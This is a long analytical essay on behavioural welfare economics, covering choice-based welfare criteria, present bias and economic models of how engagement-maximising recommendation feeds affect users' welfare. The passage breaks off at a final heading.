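Slips of attention are the easy cases. Someone who has lost track of time is like the pedestrian, and she would probably be glad if the app showed her a clock. It is harder when she knows exactly what she will give up by watching for another forty minutes and does it anyway. Her choice at night then stays in the domain, and so does her earlier choice to set the timer, unless she misunderstood something when she set it. In that case, P* doesn't rank the two evenings. People who call the longer evening weakness of will are giving priority to her morning choice, and they need an argument for doing so.

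Setting the timer can also be the mistake. In the morning she doesn't know what kind of day she will have, and if it is dreadful, she chooses at night with information she lacked when she set the timer. People who design self-control tools tend to assume that the earlier choice is wiser. That may usually be right, but the earlier choice needs checking just as the later one does.

On a strict reading of Bernheim's first condition, a reader fooled by a clickbait headline for the first time hasn't misread the information available to her. She had only the headline, and the publisher got the facts wrong. But she was not correctly informed about where the link led, so Bernheim's premises still don't require anyone to defer to her click as a choice of the advert. By the tenth such headline from the same site, she has the relevant information, and if she ignores it she also meets the strict condition.

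Whether to count choices driven by a compulsive habit depends largely on what is going wrong. In earlier work on drug addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that addictive substances damage the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so an addict who sees a cue expects too much from the drug. They concluded that analysts should disregard choices made in the presence of such cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. Bernheim now stresses that this argument rests on evidence about the neurobiology of substance addiction and doesn't justify the same conclusion wherever people are inconsistent over time. Extending it to a social media app would require comparable evidence about the app.

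Some compulsions don't involve a false belief. The woman who keeps checking for messages may know that there are none. Bernheim and Rangel remark in a footnote that an analyst might also consider impairments that stop people from doing what they want. That seems a sensible addition, but the analyst then has to distinguish people who can't stop from people who don't want to.

He should also be able to point to a setting in which she chooses differently. Bernheim imagines an economist who claims that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it and is a prisoner of habit. If nothing ever gets Norman to order a salad, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the economist. A user who deletes an app whenever she has a quiet moment and reinstalls it whenever she is bored does at least make conflicting choices.

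None of this answers Sen's objection. The woman who sat through her friend's stand-up routine out of loyalty knew what she was watching, so her choice stays in the domain. The analyst will infer from it that the routine was good for her, because Bernheim's second premise assumes she was trying to benefit herself.

An objective-list theorist will also reject the deference to direct judgements. If a well-informed user values celebrity gossip above her friends, Bernheim regards any disagreement with her as a difference of opinion about what makes a good life. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes other grounds for deferring to her, such as respect for her autonomy, that hold even if she is wrong about what is good for her. A company that relies on these grounds can claim to respect its users, which is different from claiming that its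 product is good for them.

### When little is left to rank

One complaint about P* is that it may rank very few options. Because its definition requires "never", one hour no longer ranks above three if the viewer picks three hours over one on a single evening in a thousand, in a frame that counts. Logs of online behaviour are full of such exceptions, including misclicks and evenings when she had flu, and the analyst has to deal with them before P* is of much use. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if the domain covered every conceivable situation, choices might conflict so often that they would be nearly useless as a guide.

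A gap in the ranking can also help the company. Suppose it changes the app so that a viewer who used to watch for twenty minutes an evening now watches for sixty. An analyst who counts both the timer and the autoplay choice can't say that the change harmed her, but he can't say that it benefited her either, so P* doesn't support an executive who cites her watch time as proof of value.

Sometimes a partial answer is enough. Bernheim gives the example of an object for which someone would accept amounts between $3 and $5, depending on the frame. If every frame counts, the analyst doesn't try to find the one true price. He concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 to her and at most $5. If V(f) is the amount she would accept in frame f, then

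lowest V(f) ≤ value to her ≤ highest V(f)

The object is worth providing if it costs $2 to provide, but not if it costs $6. The analyst is unsure only when the cost is between $3 and $5. If there is evidence that some of the frames confused her, he can drop those frames, which can narrow the range.

The range can be narrow even when choices conflict sharply. Bernheim and his colleagues studied American workplace pensions, where employees tend to stay with whatever contribution their employer sets by default. Workers behave as if changing it were extremely costly, but most explanations of this behaviour imply that the cost would look tiny in some other frame. Estimates of which default is best still hardly depended on which frames counted, because only workers who change their contribution bear the cost, and they are mostly people who act as if it were low. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that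 as a person's inconsistencies shrink, the welfare ranking approaches the ordinary one.

Such luck is less likely with watch time, because the disputed minutes are often the ones the company wants to evaluate. The analyst can look for evidence that one of the conflicting choices was a mistake, but Thoma thinks such evidence is hard to find, "short of talking to the agent". She still defends leaving gaps in the ranking. A customer in a cafeteria wants a snack that is healthy, tasty and cheap, and these desires may be too vague to determine how she should trade one against another. If so, a complete ranking of the snacks would be more precise than her desires are.

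Other economists want more than a partial ranking. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue for modelling how people make decisions. Such models can be used to estimate the preferences behind people's mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the idea that people have consistent underlying preferences.

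### Where the option ends and the frame begins

P* also depends on what the analyst treats as part of the option and what as part of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. If a planner chooses a car for a woman, a red car is still red, so colour belongs to the option. But "chosen by her at night" no longer applies when the planner chooses, so the time of choice belongs to the frame.

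This works well for tiredness. Watching an hour of video when she is tired is a different experience from watching it when she is fresh, so her tiredness while watching is part of the option. That option is the same whether she plans the hour in the morning or decides on it at night. Her tiredness while *choosing* is part of the frame. Bernheim describes a similar case, in which Norman orders next week's lunch either just after eating or when he is hungry, and whether he asks for a salad or a sandwich depends on when he orders.

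The suggestion works less well when people care about how they came to get something. The man who would love a crass video but hate to have clicked on it cares about who chose it, which Bernheim and Rangel would treat as part of the frame. Bernheim admits that this is an assumption. He recommends it because, if Norman cares about ordering as well as about the food, his orders don't show which lunch would be better for him when somebody else orders.

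Autoplay can be part of what a viewer chooses or only an influence on her choice. A company could say that sixty minutes of uninterrupted video is a different product from sixty minutes with a button to press after every episode. The viewer's timer and her late night would then involve different options and might no longer conflict. This description fits the participants in the Netflix experiment who used autoplay to fall asleep, since they would want the episodes to run on even if somebody else had planned their evening. But for a viewer who would have stopped if the app had waited for her, autoplay changed what she chose without adding anything she wanted. These two kinds of viewer could leave identical logs, and Bernheim thinks analysts will sometimes have to ask people what they care about to draw the distinction.

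## Can a theory of mistakes recover what people really want?

Economists who want a complete ranking of a person's options, even when her choices conflict, usually assume that she has consistent preferences and that some bias distorts her choices. An economist who knows what the bias is can correct for it, just as you can tell the time from a clock that you know is ten minutes fast.

### A bet on a fair coin

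In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Köszegi and Rabin demonstrate the method on someone who bets on a fair coin. They assume she values money equally whichever way the coin lands. Her bets then show how likely she thinks each side is, and an analyst can compare her beliefs with the true odds. If her beliefs are wrong, the analyst looks for a theory of her mistake that also explains what she does elsewhere.

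In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a person choosing between two bets on a coin flip. The first pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails, and the second pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. She takes the first bet if the coin has just come up heads three times, but the second if she hasn't seen any flips. After three tails, she makes the mirror image of her first choice. She seems to be committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

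Suppose she gives tails a 60 per cent chance after three heads. The last row of the table shows a bet on a new coin that she knows is fair.

| Bet | Heads pays | Tails pays | Average payout she expects | True average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old coin, favouring tails | $85 | $120 | $106 | $102.50 |
| Old coin, favouring heads | $120 | $90 | $102 | $105 |
| New coin, favouring heads | $120 | $89 | $104.50 | $104.50 |

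She would do $2 better on average with the new coin, because she would bet on it sensibly. But if she can pick the coin, she will stay with the old one because she thinks she can predict it, so giving her that choice doesn't correct her mistake.

An analyst who knows about the gambler's fallacy can use it to learn about tastes that are less obvious than a taste for money. Suppose someone is betting on a coin flip and the prizes are berries. After six heads, she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round. After six tails she wants the reverse, and when she has seen no flips she doesn't mind. If she expects tails after a run of heads, she is arranging to get blueberries in the outcome she thinks more likely, so she must like blueberries better. An analyst who ignored the fallacy would conclude that her taste in berries depends on the coin. Köszegi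 and Rabin say that preferences are "revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior".

A viewer could commit the gambler's fallacy with a feed. After six dull clips, she may keep swiping because she thinks a good one is due. If the chance of a good clip is the same at every swipe, some of her swipes come from a false belief, and a company that treats them all as signs of enthusiasm overestimates how much she likes the clips. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know what she expects. The company can estimate the true odds from its own data, but its log contains no bets from which to infer her expectations.

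Köszegi and Rabin also suggest asking people to bet on their own behaviour. A person attaches a small payment to one of her future options and gets the money only if she later chooses it. If she would commit to exercise in advance, always bets that she will exercise, and then always watches television, they conclude that she overestimates her self-control. A company could offer the viewer with the twenty-minute timer a similar bet each morning on how long she will watch. The payment has to be too small to change what she does, or she might bet on twenty minutes to give herself a reason to stop. If she stops on one night in four, even a small bet may be a useful incentive, and losing it no longer proves that she misjudged herself. Köszegi and Rabin say they have found no way round this problem.

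A wrong forecast doesn't show which of a person's choices was better for them. In one example from the literature, a pregnant woman expects to give birth without anaesthetic and would commit to that now if she could, but she asks for it during labour. She may have *projection bias*, the tendency to underestimate how much her preferences will change when her circumstances do. If so, she hadn't appreciated how bad the pain would be, and her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, which would make her earlier choice the better guide. Both theories explain her behaviour, but they imply opposite policies.

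Kőszegi and Rabin describe experimental evidence of projection bias. Heroin addicts stated what they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who were currently satisfied offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although all were long-time addicts valuing the same future dose. The viewer may make the same mistake when she sets her timer in the morning.

### The long-run view

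The β in the example of the viewer's timer comes from the best-known theory of mistakes over time, the model of present bias, which the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997. The full version also has a steady discount for each day of delay, δ. On day *k*, a person values her present and future as

Uₖ = u(cₖ) + β[δu(cₖ₊₁) + δ²u(cₖ₊₂) + …]

Here u(cₖ) is the value of what she does or consumes that day.

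Say that an hour of videos is worth 8 to her on the night. An hour's language lesson is worth nothing on the night but 10 the next day. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95:

| When she decides | Videos | Lesson | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week before | 0.7 × 0.95⁷ × 8 ≈ 3.91 | 0.7 × 0.95⁸ × 10 ≈ 4.64 | The lesson |
| On the night | 8 | 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 = 6.65 | The videos |

An economist who can measure these values can infer β and δ from them. A week ahead, β reduces the value of both options by the same proportion, so the viewer's choice depends only on δ. If she would then accept as little as 9.5 on the night in place of 10 the day after, δ is 0.95. If she would accept as little as 6.65 once the night arrives, β × δ is 0.665, so β is 0.7. Economists who treat β as a bias set it to 1 and use the resulting values to measure her welfare. By this *long-run criterion*, the lesson is worth 9.5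 and the videos 8, so watching the videos is a mistake that leaves her 1.5 worse off.

Bernheim complains that using terms like "present bias" and "self-control problems" means assuming this conclusion. As with the viewer's timer, the same choices could come from someone who worries too much about the future, and he doubts that the person who plans is always wiser than the one who lives in the moment. Brain scans haven't settled the matter. They show that immediate and delayed payoffs activate different regions, but Bernheim points out that activity in the region that responds to delayed payoffs could be a sign of foresight or of needless anxiety.

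One argument for the long view doesn't require calling anything a bias. Some economists treat the viewer at each date as a separate person, and reject a plan if another would make some of these selves better off and none worse off. Nobody can choose her own past, so choices don't show how the later selves feel about what has already happened. Bernheim and Rangel therefore looked for plans that pass this test whatever those feelings are. In the present-bias model, these are the plans the viewer's first self would choose, and if the first period is short, they are close to what the long-run criterion recommends. But the economist Geir Asheim reached very different conclusions by assigning a self to each decision point instead of each date, and it's hard to see what evidence could show which approach is right.

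### Two labels for the same clicks

Bernheim has a simpler example, in which time plays no part. Suppose economists have discovered exactly how people choose. From any menu, a person picks

the option x with the highest s(x), among those for which u(x) ≥ t

where s and u are scores and t is a threshold. Norman, who by now has a doctorate in economics, says that s measures salience, meaning how strongly an option attracts attention, and u measures utility. On his reading, people take the most eye-catching option that is good enough. Norma, who has a doctorate too, thinks he has the labels the wrong way round, and that people take the best option among those they notice. Their daughter Felicity thinks both scores are preferences, and that people struggle to reconcile them. All three predict the same choice from every menu, but they disagree about what is good for people.

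Imagine that a user chooses from her feed by this rule, with a threshold of 4:

| Post | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzle | 10 | 2 |
| Insult to her football team | 9 | 5 |
| Wedding photos | 6 | 7 |
| Gardening tip | 4 | 9 |

She clicks on the insult. A system that ranks posts by predicted engagement will learn this and put the insult at the top. If Norman is right, the insult is the least valuable of the three posts that meet her threshold, and the gardening tip would be best for her. If Norma is right, the insult is the best post she noticed, and the company could only improve on it by drawing her attention to the chess puzzle. The engineers could predict her clicks perfectly and still not know which post is best for her.

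Putting a bigger picture on the chess puzzle might help the engineers tell which reading is right. If Norma's is right, the picture could lift the puzzle over the threshold, and the user would click on it. If Norman's is right, the picture would only make a post that isn't good enough more noticeable, and she would still choose the insult. But this test works only if the engineers already know that a bigger picture makes the puzzle more noticeable without making it more enjoyable, which they can't learn from her clicks.

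Sometimes there is little evidence for deciding which choice is the mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, cite studies in which the weather at the moment of decision affected choices that had no immediate consequences. They know of no objective grounds for saying that rain distorts judgement and sunshine doesn't, or the reverse.

Kőszegi and Rabin accept that choices alone can't reveal welfare, and computer scientists have proved a similar result for learning systems. But Kőszegi and Rabin argue that standard economics has the same problem. If someone always picks cake over a painful death, her choices don't rule out that she would be happiest if death were her only option. Only common sense does. They say every economist has to assume something, so the assumptions should be reasonable. This is a strong defence of their reading of the coin example, where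 the alternative is to suppose that people enjoy losing money on tails. It helps less with the insult and the gardening tip, because both readings are reasonable.

### Asking how it felt

Feelings might settle which label is right when choices can't. Bernheim lists the psychologist Daniel Kahneman among those who have urged economists to measure well-being directly. Kahneman wrote on the subject with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin in 1997. Economists who take this approach distinguish *decision utility*, which explains what a person chooses, from *experienced utility*, which is how good the outcome feels to her. By this standard, staying up late with the app is a mistake if going to bed would have felt better overall.

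This suits a hedonist, but people also care about things other than their own experience. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine Norma, a vegan who cooks her vegetables in olive oil. She knows they would taste better in butter, and she is so forgetful that she wouldn't remember using it or feel guilty afterwards. Butter would therefore give her the better experience, yet she chooses the oil. It would be odd to call that a mistake. Someone who watches a harrowing report about a famine because she thinks she ought to know about it is in much the same position.

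Researchers usually find out how people feel by asking them. Bernheim has several objections to this, including one about wording. At a party, Norma says that she would be happier with wine, but she takes a soft drink because she is driving home. By "happier" she means something narrower than "better off", so she isn't contradicting herself. Asking about satisfaction with life as a whole would cover more, but people may still weigh the parts of their lives differently when they answer than when they choose. If Norma's parents used to tell her how satisfied she must feel after finishing something difficult, she may give too much weight to effort when she answers. If a company asked whether she was satisfied with her session, she might then rate a dull tutorial above a comedy she loved.

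Some researchers message people at intervals to ask how they feel at that moment, instead of asking general questions. Their data can show that the viewer enjoyed the evening and felt terrible at breakfast, but not how much enjoyment would make up for the bad morning. Whether she should stop watching when her timer goes off depends on that trade-off.

The numbers on the scale cause trouble too. People who answer from 1 to 7 have to decide for themselves what a 4 means, and many may use it for whatever is normal for them. In that case,

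reported well-being = 4 + (well-being now − usual well-being)

If a company makes every session a little worse, its users' ratings will fall, then climb back to 4 as they get used to the change. Bernheim suspects something like this happens with colostomy patients, whose bowel empties through an opening in the abdomen. They report being about as happy as everyone else, yet they are often willing to pay large sums to have the operation reversed. People may also dislike admitting they are sad. In pilot surveys Bernheim ran with the economist Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4, although ratings that low were common for the past.

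Bernheim still thinks the answers are useful, because they are correlated with what people choose. He would use them to predict what people *would* choose if they understood the consequences. For example, if people misjudge how much a long commute will bother them, reports from those who already have one may help predict where the others would live if they judged correctly. The analyst can ask about both "happiness" and "satisfaction", add other measures, and see which combination predicts best, without having to decide which word is right. Bernheim says that in experiments this method greatly reduced the errors from taking reports at face value.

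This is a sensible way to use a survey about an app, but to check his predictions, the analyst needs real choices that he already trusts. For late-night viewing, he would have to decide whether to trust the choices people make in the morning or at night.

### The rational agent inside

Correcting for a bias makes sense only if there are consistent preferences underneath it. Infante and colleagues call the search for them "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman, and say that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's lapses of attention and self-control in detail, but they assume that the agent inside is rational without explaining how it reasons.

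One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational to value a mug more than twice as much because you already have it, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The same problem arises when hunger affects what people order for the following week, as it did with Norman's lunch. It isn't obvious that they could work out whether to prefer an apple or a Mars bar by reasoning better.

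Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same energy, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the cheaper one is better whatever she thinks of it. A bettor who misjudges the odds on a fair coin is also clearly mistaken, since those odds don't depend on her opinion. But there is no comparable standard for ranking an hour of comfort against an hour of sleep.

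Sugden answers several replies to the critique in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise "nudging" people towards better choices, replied, in Sugden's rough paraphrase, that the errors are so obvious and important that there is no need to wait for a definition. Sugden finds this frustrating, because he was criticising what economists had written about error when they explained their recommendations. He thinks people's sense of what matters to them may depend on the situation just as much as their choices do. If so, the viewer who cares about sleep in the morning and comfort at night has no inner self who has already decided which matters more.

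Bernheim largely agrees with the critique but argued in 2021 that it doesn't apply to his own approach. According to Sugden, Bernheim says he corrects only errors of fact or logic and leaves people's direct judgements alone, so he doesn't need to assume a rational agent inside each person. Sugden accepts this for Norma's boxes of fruit but not for the study of compound interest, which treated people's valuations of the plain $24 as more reliable than their valuations of the equivalent investment. Sugden says a rate of return and a final sum are two ways of describing the same investment, like two languages.

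The comparison with languages isn't quite fair, because someone who can't do the calculation understands only one of them. She knows what $24 will buy. Sugden's stronger point is that ordinary people may not work out the facts first and then apply their tastes to them. If they don't, an analyst can't always correct their mistakes about the facts without changing their tastes. Thoma concludes that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives the critique, and that the critique gives too little support to Sugden's more radical alternative.

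### A feed you can leave

In 2004, Sugden proposed an alternative, the *opportunity criterion*, under which having more options is in a person's interest whether or not her choices are consistent. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can tell that a bigger pension would be better without knowing whether you will spend it on a cruise, your children or a home for stray dogs.

By this standard, a free feed that the viewer can leave at any time increases her opportunities, because it adds something she can do with her evening and removes nothing. This is true even if videos autoplay and she stays until midnight, as long as she can turn the app off. But the company can't cite her watch time in its favour, because the criterion depends only on what she could have done. If the company hides the switch for autoplay, or makes it hard for her to take her contacts to another app, it reduces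 her opportunities even if she watches more. If it replaces one feed with another, neither set of options includes the other, so the criterion doesn't show which feed is better.

A user may be free to leave an app but have to give up more by leaving than she once did. If all her friends now arrange their weekends on the app, she has lost the chance to make those plans with them elsewhere. Sugden accepts that in a market, other people's choices can shrink a person's opportunities as well as expand them, and says this is why markets can't be fair.

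The criterion works least well for someone who wants to quit an app but doesn't. Sugden regards people as autonomous if they feel in control of what they do, as nearly all the participants in the Netflix experiment said they did. But he concedes that his book says relatively little about people who recognise that they have a self-control problem, beyond a "perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are. He imagines residents of a small town who wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket but can't resist its range and prices. Someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls an app might feel the same way about it, and might prefer not to have the option of using it. Dold and Rizzo argue that people who care about their sense of agency could rank sets of options in a way that violates the criterion.

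Sugden does leave room for rules that people would want for themselves. Most customers will admit they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who requires insurers to display important clauses prominently. Similarly, users who admit they lose track of time could ask for a clock on the screen. But if users say they know how late it is, Sugden's argument gives a regulator no grounds for requiring one.

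## What happens when a well-meaning platform maximises engagement?

A company may want only to make its users better off, and accept that some of what they watch is a mistake. If it can measure only how long they stay, it will probably still try to make them stay longer. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled what then happens to the users. They assumed that the company means well, so that any harm in the model comes from its beliefs about its users and not from its need to sell advertising.

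They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it to please her. She may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping someone would move the bowl. If she had finished a bowl of salad, the host could have more safely guessed that she wanted more.

### Wanting more and taking more

As in the simplest version of the model, *v* is the average value of an item to the user, *W* is the value of the same time elsewhere, and *q* is the chance that she still wants more after each item. Her impulsive side adds *p*, the chance that an item makes her take the next one before she has considered leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the content. (One sentence in their paper describes *q* as the chance that she is done, but their formulas are right only if it is the chance that she wants to continue.)

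A visit then has two phases. The first lasts until she has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. She gains *v* − *W* from each, and her impulses change nothing, because she would have carried on anyway. In the second phase, further items are worth nothing to her and each costs her *W* in time. She watches at least one of them with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on, and *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). Putting the phases together:

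session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here is her welfare as her deliberate side judges it, and she stays away if a visit would have negative utility.

Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 3, and compare four feeds:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
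| More moreish | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both double the length of her visits. An A/B test that counts items watched would score them equally, although the second doubles what she gets from a visit and the third halves it.

If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, each item added to her session lowers her utility by 1. At *p* = 0.8 she watches six items and her utility falls to zero. The company has seen engagement triple, but if *p* rises any further, one of its heaviest users deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

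Quitting protects the user only if she knows what her visits are worth, and the model assumes that she does. If *p* were 0.9 but she thought it was 0.5, she would expect a utility of 3 from each visit, get −5, and keep coming back.

### Moreish and good

It doesn't follow that the company should make *p* as small as it can. Funny clips may be both better and harder to stop watching. In the last column below, *v* rises with *p*:

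| *p* | Items per session | Utility if *v* stays at 3 | Utility if *v* = 3 + 2*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |

With the funnier clips, she is best off at *p* = 0.5, where she watches one more item than she wants. A company that maximises engagement keeps raising *p* to about 0.88, when a session lasts nine or ten items and is worth nothing to her. The company can't tell where to stop, because session length doesn't depend on *v* and so is the same in both columns.

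Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can be worse for a user than the best available one only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her interest for longer (a higher *q*) while giving her less per item (a lower *v*). If the most engaging feed is no more moreish than the best one, its extra length must come from a higher *q*, which would make her better off unless *v* were lower.

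The second reason applies even to people with perfect self-control. Suppose someone wants to mend a puncture, and *p* is 0. Clear instructions with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5 take her two videos and give her a utility of 4. A drawn-out series with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8 takes five videos and gives her 2.5. She chooses to watch each one because she still can't mend the puncture.

Engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose moreishness *p* never exceeds 0.1, value *v* is always within 0.1 of 3, and a user's sessions last four items on the feed that is best for her. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, a company that maximises engagement lowers her utility by at most about 1.1, out of around 8. But the company can't confirm from session lengths that its content meets either condition.

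### Telling chips from salad

A short survey after each session could help. Suppose users report, with some error, what the session was worth to them. For the two feeds with an average session of four items, the model predicts these average answers:

| Items watched in the session | Feed that interests her for longer | More moreish feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 |

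On the first feed, she wanted every item she watched. On the second, *p* is higher than *q*, so a very long session probably reflects impulse more than interest. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, beyond some length, longer sessions are worth less if *p* is higher than *q* and more if *q* is higher. If the two are equal, she wanted about half of a long session, so longer sessions are worth more only if *v* is over twice *W*. If answers improve with length for a while and then get worse, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. All this assumes that the answers track utility, which Bernheim's examples give some reason to doubt.

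The company could also ask her how long she meant to stay. Someone who wanted two items and watched four has *p*/(1 − *p*) = 2, so *p* is 2/3. Unwanted viewing is useful to measure, but minimising it would be a poor goal, because with the funnier clips she was best off watching one item too many, and someone who never visits has no unwanted viewing.

The number of visitors is informative too, because people differ in what else they could be doing. On the starting feed, people visit if their *W* is below 3. On the feed with *p* = 2/3, a visit is worth 6 − 4*W*, so only people with a *W* below 1.5 keep visiting. They watch twice as much as before, so an analyst who studies only active users will think the change succeeded.

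Reminders to take a break can help test whether content is moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item that has little value, isn't moreish and doesn't satisfy the user. If one item in five, chosen at random, is a break worth nothing, her average session on the feed with *p* = 0.8 falls from 6 items to about 4.3, and her utility rises from 0 to about 1.7. On the starting feed, the same breaks only waste her time, and her utility falls from 4 to 3.5. If many people leave straight after a break, the content was probably moreish.

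Autoplay provides a similar test in reverse. If it adds far more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. In both tests, the engineers have to assume that the feature mainly affects impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't confirm this.

They also consider a page that offers several videos to choose from. Having to choose interrupts her, but any of the thumbnails can catch her impulsive side. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so, five thumbnails catch her 67 per cent of the time and ten catch her 89 per cent of the time. More options also give her deliberate side a better best option. A company that chooses the number of options to maximise engagement will tend to offer too many, though not always, because she may become pickier when she expects to get drawn in.

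### Coming back

Since the deliberate side decides whether to visit, return visits look like a better measure than session length. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses return rates to separate utility from engagement. But *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that the two measures are correlated on one platform. People came back sooner after longer sessions, whichever cut-off between 2 and 38 minutes the researchers used to define "longer". The data are observational, and the pattern may arise because heavy users both have longer sessions and return sooner.

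People may also return out of habit. In economic theories of addiction, past use changes how much a person wants something now. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this effect out of their model. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies such a theory to large-scale data on short videos and reports "severe addiction patterns". To the extent that habit brings people back, their return is weaker evidence that they think the last visit was worth it.

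The same paper mentions that a company could use its simulator of addicted users to keep adults coming back without burning them out. Any method of measuring moreishness can serve that purpose. A well-meaning company would use it to make its feed less moreish where that helps users, while another company could use it to keep *p* just below the point where users quit.

### Recommending what is good for people

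Even if a company knows which items are best for a user, recommending them may not help her. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item two scores: *enrichment*, its real value to the user, and *temptation*, its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

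Suppose a user gives the two scores equal weight. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Thriller | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Revising for an exam | 12 | 0 | 6 |

If she would otherwise be scrolling, the company should recommend the thriller. If it recommends only the documentary, she will go to the other app and get 1 instead of 6. But if she would otherwise be revising, the thriller leaves her 6 worse off, and the company should recommend the documentary, which she will ignore, or nothing.

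Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, whatever most raises the user's expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that she won't choose it. The company therefore has to know what she would do instead. It also has to estimate enrichment. Anwar and colleagues estimate it from ratings, assuming that people care more about enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. That is plausible for films, but ratings can also reflect temptation, and the method only partly allows for this.

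### Popular and niche tastes

Engagement can also mislead a company about users with perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), by Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, models a platform that makes repeated recommendations and learns from what each user picks. Most users prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, but the platform doesn't know at first which kind each user is.

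A chess enthusiast may watch football highlights if nothing better is on offer. The highlights are worth 2 to her and a chess lecture would be worth 10, but each counts as one view. Since most people would ignore the lecture, a company that wants views fills the page with football and never learns that she would prefer chess. In the model, the policy that maximises engagement never shows niche items.

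Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar propose mixing in some niche items early on to find out who likes them. In their model, this policy comes close to maximising both utility and engagement. It reduces engagement only slightly because the platform can show a niche item alongside popular ones, so people who don't want it still have something to watch. The model is deliberately simple, with only one kind of niche and users who never tire of what they like. But a company could adopt the policy without deciding which of a user's choices are mistakes.

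### When creators respond

The models above take the supply of content as given. On a real platform, people make posts and videos to suit the ranking. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who can invest in quality or in tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks are cheaper and users dislike them. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that she would still rather watch than leave. In one version of the model,

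engagement = quality + tricks

utility = quality − tricks/*t* + *a*

where *t* is her tolerance for tricks and *a* is what she would get from a plain post that took no effort.

Suppose *t* and *a* are both 1, all users are alike, and tricks take no effort. If one creator's post gives users positive utility, a rival can match its quality, add a few more tricks and rank above it. Competition continues until users get zero utility. If the platform instead chose posts at random, creators would have no reason to make any effort, and each user would get a utility of 1 from a plain post. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when all users are alike and *a* is positive, ranking by engagement is always worse for them than picking at random. When users differ in their tolerance, either method can be better for them.

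In this model, quality and tricks rise together because a creator who uses more tricks has to offer more quality or users will leave. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in ratings of tweets by 1,730 people, using the author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. They found a weak correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. But likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets attract likes.

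When all users are alike, making tricks easier raises the average quality of what they watch, because creators put less effort into tricks and have more left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could make tricks easier by publishing how they rank posts, as X did with its weights, so that creators don't have to work it out themselves. But higher quality doesn't necessarily make users better off. When tricks take no effort and *a* is positive, quality is at its highest, but users still get no benefit because the tricks cancel it out.

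Ranking by engagement may not even produce the most engagement. If users vary enough in what they will tolerate, each creator aims at a small group and has little to gain from investing in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which a platform would get more engagement by ranking on quality instead, though it would need some way to measure quality.

### Training the algorithm yourself

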